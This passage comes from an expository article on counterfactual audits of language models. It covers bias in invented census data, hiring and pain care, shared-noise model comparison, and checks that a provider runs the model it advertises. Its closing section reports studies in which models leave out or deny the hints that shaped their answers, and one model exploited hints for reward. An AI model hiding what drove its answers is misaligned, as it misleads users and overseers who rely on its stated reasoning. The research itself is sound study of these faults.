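| Age | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Sex | Researchers change it | Researchers change it |
| Citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, children, occupation | Model writes them again | Stay the same |
| Income | Model writes it again | Model writes it again |

With Llama, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This held for both effects, and the total effect varied more from person to person. Chatzi and colleagues call the effects moderate. Their summary groups unchanged incomes with those that moved in the expected direction, so it would still hold if nearly all incomes had stayed the same.

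Some of the extra variation in the total effect may come from misaligned noise, as in Captain Maeve's story, if the new occupation has more or fewer tokens than the old one. This can't happen with the direct effect, because the replay starts at the income.

### The order of the attributes

A replay can change only what the model writes after the altered attribute, so the measured effects depend on the order of the attributes. If income had come before sex in the list, the total effect of sex on income would have been zero. The men the model invented could still have been richer on average than the women, if it wrote "male" more often after a high income.

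The actual order also has odd consequences. Race comes after sex, so changing a person's sex can also change their race, and the resulting difference in income counts toward the total effect of sex. Education comes after income, so the direct effect does not hold education equal between the man and the woman, though a study of real pay usually would.

Each person is also an entry in a list, and the model has the earlier entries in its context. If the model tends to vary the entries, it might generate an income partly because it differs from the last few. The results therefore describe particular entries in particular lists, and the 114 people are not 114 independent tests.

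### Equal medians

Among the people Llama generated, men and women had exactly the same median income, so a researcher who compared only the medians would have found no effect of sex. Individual incomes can still depend on sex when the medians are equal. For example, a model could give men incomes $5,000 higher than women in the same occupation, while the women it generates happen to have better-paid occupations.

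| Person | Original income | Income with the other sex |
|---|---|---|
| Male cook | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| Male clerk | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Male manager | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| Female clerk | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Female accountant | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Female doctor | $90,000 | $95,000 |

Both medians are $50,000, and the women's average is higher than the men's, yet every person would earn more as a man. The median also depends only on the middle of the distribution, so it can stay the same when high or low incomes change.

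Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the original incomes alone could not have revealed the effect. That is true of the medians, but changing each person's sex and using interventional sampling would have been enough to find an average effect. Replay needs fewer runs and also shows what would have happened to each person.

### Education and occupation

To measure how race affected education, Chatzi and colleagues numbered the levels of education from 1 for high school to 5 for a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. With Ministral, people the model had described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander would have had more education on average if they had belonged to any other race, while Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and technology toward the humanities. Llama gave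 similar results.

The 158 people from Ministral fall into six racial categories, an average of about 26 each, so at least some of these results depend on few people. But the pattern resembles common stereotypes and appears in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Whether a difference between the original and counterfactual text counts as bias depends on the task. Income and education differ between groups in actual census data, and a model that imitates such data might be meant to reproduce those differences. The same differences would be hard to defend in advice about what salary to ask for.

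### Swapping names in job applications

Audits of decisions avoid this difficulty, because two people with the same qualifications should get the same answer. The method comes from labour economics. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Since only the name changes, such an experiment measures a direct effect.

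Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of experiment with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, with identical education and work history but different names. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points a large field experiment had found at Fortune 500 companies. The 13 models from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation is a single model.

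More decisions changed than these averages show. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which had the gap of 3.01 points, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most of the changes cancelled out. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so each pair should show how the same application would have fared under another name. But commercial services can give different answers even at that setting, which may explain some of the changes.

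### Adding realistic details

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate could remove nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would use. They took 111 real information technology résumés and varied the name and pronouns. They wrote four instructions against bias, used each in every setting, and averaged the results. The realistic prompts added a company's name, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some of these prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

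With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. Adding details produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and they answered only "yes" or "no".

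The effect of a given detail was hard to predict. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's description made little difference, although Karvonen and Marks had suspected that they were responsible. The explanations did not help detect the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

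### Correcting the gap in the activations

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. For each layer, they averaged the activations over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference. They divided each number in it by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction u. If b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the edit changes an activation v to

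v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction u. The edit moves every activation to position b, midway between the groups, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every token at every layer. Unlike LEACE, the concept-erasure method in the Mr Keller example, this edit also removes any variation along u that is unrelated to race.

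The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all of them. The directions worked on real résumés even though they came from short artificial texts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain a rise of this size. If one group's rate is 12 points above the other's, the average changes by at most 6 points when both move to a common rate between them. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer might accept this side effect, but a test that only measures the gap between groups would not detect it.

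### Two audits from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 40 names with 12 profiles in each of three areas: hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it among four. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. In hiring, Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher, and the acceptance rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

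A result like this is only informative if the test could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.5 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.1 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants in the hiring rankings. Their estimates for lending and triage were less precise.

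One of their extra tests shows how easily an audit can create a false effect. When they reworded the instructions, Black-sounding names appeared to receive lower ratings. But their schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications given White-sounding names. The difference disappeared when they compared the same applications under different names.

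These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company descriptions, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. The newer models may be fairer, but only a test with realistic details could show that.

The other audit concerns medicine, where doctors in the United States have treated the pain of Black patients less than that of White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex through explicit labels or names. They ran some models in several settings, for 24 configurations in total. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant when the correction was applied within each configuration,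 all of them in favour of Black patients. On 50 cases written by a clinician, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise and could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered them.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes. In one test, Ministral 3 14B decided whether to recommend a strong opioid. The table shows how often its decision differed between two runs.

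| Patient's race or sex | Seed | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 17.1% |
| Different | Different | 18.8% |
| Different | Same | 7.6% |

The first row shows that nearly all of the 18.8 per cent comes from the new random draws, so that figure is not strong evidence of bias. The 7.6 per cent is closer to the effect of the changed description, provided the seed fixed the noise. Young and Matthews did not confirm this directly, because they never sent the same prompt twice with the same seed. The changes went in both directions and did not significantly disadvantage any group overall.

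Sharing a seed made no clear difference in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. A model that reasons at length may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, so two runs have many chances to diverge.

### What a changed name changes

Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes more than the applicant's apparent race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, checked what models infer from names. Four models identified the intended race every time, but some also associated Black-sounding names with lower social status. One model did so for 93 per cent of these names and another for none. No model rated a White-sounding name as lower status. If a model treats two applicants differently, we can't tell from the name alone whether it responded to race, status or how common the name is.

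The same problem affects colleges. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a college affiliation. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit to the activations reduced this gap too, even though its directions came from other texts. Karvonen and Marks take this as their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. But if models associate race with status, the direction for race may also include some status, and removing it would remove the effects of both.

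Individual names also have their own effects. In the pain study, Gemma 3 12B rated patients from the other groups 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, though both names stood for White men. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men, when the model mostly gave slightly lower ratings to that one name.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with other ways of signalling race in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled race with a name, an explicit label, African American dialect or an earlier conversation with a user from the group. They measured how each signal changed the answer to each question, and then how strongly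 the changes from two signals were correlated.

Different lists of names for the same group gave almost identical patterns, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users under some signals and White users under others.

The correlation between Black and White users was 0.98 when both were identified by the same kind of signal, higher than the 0.66 between different signals for the same group. The format may explain part of this difference, since adding any note about the user's name can change an answer, whatever group the name suggests. Still, an audit that uses only names cannot establish how a model treats Black users who write in dialect or state their race.

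### From descriptions to decisions

A model can associate a group with certain occupations or incomes without using the association when it makes a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction for surnames. If a model connects a surname with an elite university, that is evidence of an association, but a claim that its decisions are unfair needs a separate test.

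The census and hiring results illustrate the difference. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the race of invented Asian Americans to Black, Llama 3 8B-Instruct moved them out of science and technology. Its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, had the largest preference for Black-sounding names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. The two versions may differ, but a prediction of the hiring decisions based on the census data would probably have got the direction of the bias wrong. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid discrimination more in recognisable decisions, such as hiring, than in invented data.

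Descriptions matter more directly when someone uses them to make a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied somewhat with the name, mostly in the unusually positive or negative summaries. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. An audit that compares average hiring rates could miss this, because candidates who lose an interview over the wording of a summary are offset by others who gain one.

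## Giving two models the same noise: comparing and verifying them

In the Louvre experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues gave an edited model the same sampling noise as the original to find out what the edit had changed. Researchers can give any two models the same noise to measure which performs better. A customer can use shared noise to check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

### Taking luck out of a comparison

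Developers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the models sample their answers, the scores depend partly on chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when nine models answered mathematics tests with 20 different seeds. The scores varied most on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions.

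In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose using the same sampling noise for both models, which they call coupled generation. They give the example of someone comparing two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With independent noise, the copies will answer some questions differently, and it may take many answers to conclude that they are equally good. If the copies share noise, they give the same answer to every question.

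Coupled generation is easy to run. The evaluator starts both models from the first token with the same seed, so each position gets the same Gumbel numbers in both runs.

Each Gumbel number belongs to a token, so the models need the same vocabulary. The vocabularies of different versions of one model often differ only in control tokens. Mistral 7B version 0.3, for example, has 768 more tokens than its predecessors. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use the larger vocabulary for both models and give the tokens missing from the smaller one a probability of zero.

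Models from different developers may split words into tokens differently, so that "unhappy" is one token for one model and two for the other. In principle, an evaluator could convert both into models that write one character at a time, then use the same noise in both for each character. But the available conversions are approximate, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that converting the models might change how they compare.

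### The variance of a difference

Suppose one model answers a question correctly with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6. Let X be 1 if the first model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Y be the same for the second. The evaluator wants to estimate the average of X − Y, which is 0.1. How many answers this takes depends on the variance:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

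The variances of X and Y are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With independent noise the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 0.45. If the noise is shared and the better model is right whenever the other one is, both are right with probability 0.6. The covariance is then 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the variance of the difference is 0.45 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.09. The evaluator therefore needs only a fifth as many samples, for example 225 pairs of answers instead of 1,125 for a standard error of 0.02.

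Only the covariance within each question matters here. Asking two models the same questions already takes advantage of any correlation in their scores that comes from both failing the hard questions in a benchmark.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing noise reduces the variance in two situations where the answer is a single token:

- If only two answers are possible, any sampler with counterfactual stability will do. The better model is then right whenever the other one is, as in the example.
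- If more answers are possible, their proof requires Gumbel-max and two models with sufficiently similar probabilities.

The second condition is stricter than it needs to be. Lorberbom and colleagues' formula for the chance that an outcome stays the same also gives the chance that both models choose the correct token. If they choose it with probabilities p and q, the formula implies

P(both right) ≥ pq / (p + q − pq)

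because the larger of two positive numbers is never more than their sum. The denominator equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is below 1. Both models are therefore right together more often than the pq that independent noise would give, however different they are.

The size of the saving depends on how much the models' wrong answers overlap. In the example, the variance is 0.09 if both models divide their wrong answers among the options in the same proportions. If they never give the same wrong answer, the variance is about 0.34 and the saving is only a quarter.

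Longer answers have no such guarantee. Once the models have written different tokens, their contexts differ, and the same noise may favour a correct step in one answer and an incorrect step in the other. *Cord* (2026) proves that sharing noise never increases the variance when the evaluator picks both settings at random from the same distribution, but the proof doesn't cover two fixed models.

### Measured savings

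Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantised versions of the largest one. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, so it needs less memory to run but its probabilities change slightly. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a single letter, answering each question ten times with different seeds.

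With shared noise, estimating the difference in score between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models on college computer science questions took 40 per cent fewer samples for the same accuracy. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75 per cent. Very different models had almost uncorrelated scores, so sharing the noise did not reduce the number of samples needed.

The saving was at least 10 per cent for about 40 per cent of Qwen model pairs on the computer science questions, 61 per cent on school mathematics problems, and 32 per cent on programming problems. The mathematics answers were single numbers, while the programs were much longer.

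These results limit the method's usefulness. When the answer is a single letter, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the chance of a correct answer without sampling, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge for questions with two options. Sampling is hard to avoid when the answer is a program, but fewer pairs of models benefited there. The method is most promising for comparing close versions of one model during development, because small differences take the most samples to detect.

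Shared noise can also save work in scoring. Similar models often produce identical replies when given the same noise, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that if all the replies match, the difference in scores must be zero, so the replies don't need to be scored.

### When the ranking changes

Many questions have no single correct answer, so evaluators show two models' replies to a person or a third model, which picks the better reply or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Using the same noise for both models can change which model has the highest win rate, even with unlimited samples.

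In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two prompts, and each reply is either good or bad. A model wins a comparison if its reply is good and the other model's reply is bad. We added the last row, which shows the difference between the two win rates.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good reply to prompt A | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a good reply to prompt B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
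| Average | **0.700** | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate with shared noise | **0.0525** | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |
| Win rate with independent noise | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | **0.1623** |
| Wins added by independent noise | 0.1020 | 0.1343 | 0.1323 |

Model 1 comes first with shared noise and last with independent noise. To see why, take one prompt and two models that give a good reply with probabilities s and w, where s > w. With shared noise, the stronger model wins with probability s − w and the weaker one never wins. With independent noise, the weaker model wins with probability w(1 − s) and the stronger one with probability s(1 − w), which equals (s − w) + w(1 − s). Switching to independent noise therefore adds w(1 − s) to each model's probability of winning, so the order of these two models doesn't change.

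With three models, independent noise raises win rates by different amounts for different pairs. Model 1 always gives a good reply to prompt B, so no other model beats it there by luck, and its own win rate gains nothing there either. Models 2 and 3 each gain extra wins against the other because both sometimes fail on that same prompt.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent noise may not be genuine. In their example, the ranking with shared noise matches the average chance of a good reply, which is presumably what someone choosing a model cares about. But the independent win rate also correctly answers a different question, which is how often each model wins when two people ask different models and compare replies. Their noise is independent, so Model 3 will win most often.

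The disagreement arises largely because a win rate ignores losses and ties. If we subtract each model's losses from its wins, or count a tie as half a win, the extra wins cancel out. Shared and independent noise then give the same ranking as the averages. This seems better than choosing between the two win rates, though it is exact only when replies are simply good or bad. With three or more levels of quality, sharing the noise can also change the margin between two models, and the result then depends on the sampling mechanism.

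The effect also appeared when real models answered 500 questions from LMSYS Chat 1M ten times each and GPT-4o judged the answers. With independent noise, Llama 3.1 8B and its 8-bit version both ranked first, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the original model alone ranked first, with a win rate of 0.367 against 0.356 for the 8-bit version. Shared noise also increased ties between the two by 24 per cent.

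That result makes sense, since quantising a model usually reduces its quality somewhat. The order in the other families is harder to explain. With shared noise, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B ranked above the original, and the original Mistral 7B version 0.3 ranked below both of its quantised versions. These models had tied with independent noise. Shared noise may have revealed real differences, but they are small and depend on one judge and the same 500 questions.

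### Checking which model a provider ran

Many companies sell access to open models that they run on their own computers. They can cut costs by quantising a model or substituting a smaller one, and customers can't easily tell. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models produced outputs that did not fit the original weights. Bugs can also change a model's outputs. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its system from choosing the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts.

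If the noise is known, an auditor can work out which token the advertised model would have chosen. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a test:

1. The auditor sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model on the prompt and the whole reply, which gives the logits at every position in one pass.
3. The auditor regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed and finds the token with the largest sum at each position.
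4. The auditor compares these tokens with the provider's.

At each position, the trusted copy reads the provider's text, so one different token doesn't change the context for later positions the way it would in a replay.

Even an honest provider won't match every token. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model produced 80 different replies to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always took the most likely token.

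They therefore measure how far the provider's token is from winning. With t for that token, t̂ for the auditor's, and g for the noise, the margin is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T · g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t] + T · g[t])

The margin is zero if the provider's token is the same as the auditor's. Suppose the auditor's sums are 2.10 for "blue", 2.09 for "green" and 0.40 for "purple". If the provider returned "green", the margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider returned "purple", the margin is 1.70, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

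The auditor averages the margins over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few extreme values don't dominate. The provider fails if its average lies outside the range of averages from honest runs, which the auditor measures beforehand on different hardware.

### What the test detects

Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 2,000 prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered system scores higher than one from the unaltered system, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8-bit cache changes how the system stores its record of the text so far.

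| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test needs many tokens because most of them provide no evidence. A model often gives one token nearly all the probability, so Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights produced the same token as the original 92 per cent of the time, and using the wrong seed left 76 per cent of tokens unchanged.

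An auditor without the seed can check how probable the provider's tokens are under the advertised model. For changes such as quantisation, this check needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as a test with a known seed, and a provider can cheat it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model so that its tokens had the right average probability, and the check then did little better than chance. The test with a known seed still worked, because many texts have the right average probability but a known seed leaves the provider almost no choice of text.

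The simpler check was better at detecting the higher temperature on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they recommend running several tests together.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as honest. Running the same model in vLLM and in Hugging Face's library, both widely used, gave differences about as large as those between the 8-bit cache and the original. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest range in their main results. A customer who accepts both programs would also have to accept changes of that size from a provider.

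### What each method needs

| Method | The evaluator or auditor needs | The provider must |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with shared noise | All next-token probabilities and control of the sampler | Reveal the probabilities, if the weights are secret |
| Check with a known seed | The advertised model's weights, settings and sampler code | Accept a seed |
| Check at temperature zero | The weights and settings | Allow temperature zero |
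| Check of token probabilities | The weights and settings | Do nothing extra |
| Check of activations | The weights | Send compressed activations with the reply |

At temperature zero the noise has no effect, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the original model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A provider could pass this test by running the proper model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

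Comparing activations detected 4-bit weights after two tokens. This comparison confirms that the provider ran the right network on the text, but not that the network's probabilities produced the text. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before the provider learns what the auditor will check.

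Of the items in the table, only a known seed lets an auditor test the sampler token by token at ordinary temperatures. But vLLM doesn't use FlashInfer for requests with their own seed, so an audit that uses seeds may never test the sampler that most customers get. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They outline a check for it, but the provider would have to record how each token was produced.

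For models with secret weights, only the developer can run these checks, so outsiders have to rely on the text. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of the official service on questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. The method needs neither seeds nor weights, but the auditor has to trust the official service.

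## Auditing reasons: hints, reasoning steps and the recognition of tests

An audit can show that a model's decision depends on an applicant's name without showing how the model reached it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can omit something that affected the answer. In the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when they had changed its decision. To find out what caused an answer, researchers change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes. They have done this with hints in the prompt, single sentences of the reasoning, and a model's internal recognition that it is being tested.

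### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a hint favouring one answer to the prompt, such as an opinion attributed to an expert. The models chose that answer more often, but their written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

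Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed that option was correct, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others gave it in an answer key attached to the question, said that the automatic grader expected it, or said that it came from unauthorised access to the key. The sixth only moved the option to first place, and Young left it out of the main analysis because it rarely worked.

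Young counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the option the hint pointed to. This happened 10,276 times with the other five hints. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. A second procedure searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

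| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Attached answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgement, the models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of influential hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained little of this difference.

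In the professor's row, the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Nearly all the reasoning mentions the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude judged that the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. The mention alone would warn someone checking the reasoning for undue influence, so the rate of mentions may be the more useful figure for that purpose.

Young also searched for such words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 per cent of the answers, and GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint there. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for one option, so a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the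 hint.

Results for a single model also vary greatly between studies, so no single rate describes how openly a model reports what influenced it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39 per cent of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, where the hints were more explicit. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put the figure at 59 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. In a study of logic puzzles cited by Young, R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

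Denying that a hint was present is harder to excuse than not mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then gave the hinted answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have missed, and the reasons it then writes down could still determine its answer.

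The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifying each answer with different reasoning.

### Whether the hint changed a particular answer

Leaving out a hint is a fault only if the hint changed the model's answer. Suppose a model chooses option B 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 50 per cent of the time with one, and the other options keep their proportions. If a single Gumbel-max draw decides the answer, 40 per cent of the hinted B answers would have been B anyway. A model that mentioned the hint only in the other 60 per cent would seem to conceal it 40 per cent of the time, although it had reported the hint every time it changed the answer.

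Comparing each hinted answer with one fresh unhinted answer doesn't solve this, because the unhinted run has its own noise. Even if we keep only the pairs in which the unhinted answer wasn't B, 40 per cent of the hinted answers would still have been B without the hint.

Young avoids the problem by running the models at temperature zero, where the noise has no effect. Each pair then shows how that answer would have differed without the hint, as long as the provider's computers give repeatable results. Some of the changes may still have little to do with the hint's message, because adding any text to a prompt can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Counting how often answers changed to a wrong option that the hint did not favour would show how common such changes are.

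### Moving biased reasoning to a clean prompt

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how a hint affects an answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They then chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and did the following:

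1. Cut the reasoning off after its first sentence.
2. Attach that sentence to the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The procedure resembles activation patching, except that it moves text between prompts instead of activations. The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted reasoning got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall. If they are right, a monitor looking for a single false statement may not find one.

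The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Reasoning that ends in a particular answer should make that answer more likely as more of it is supplied, even if there was no hint. Some of the 40 texts may have reached their answer without the hint's influence, because when a hint raises an answer from 30 to 40 per cent, up to three quarters of those answers would have been given without it. A useful comparison would be reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

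Another of their results doesn't have this weakness. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. This suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider its reasoning.

### Measuring the importance of a sentence

The same approach can test any sentence in the reasoning. In earlier work, researchers interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This underrates a sentence that sets up a calculation, because the answer doesn't improve until the model has done the calculation.

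Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead. To measure a sentence's importance:

1. Keep everything before the sentence, and let the model continue 100 times from there, writing a new sentence in its place.
2. Keep everything up to and including the sentence, and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
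4. Compare the final answers in the two groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

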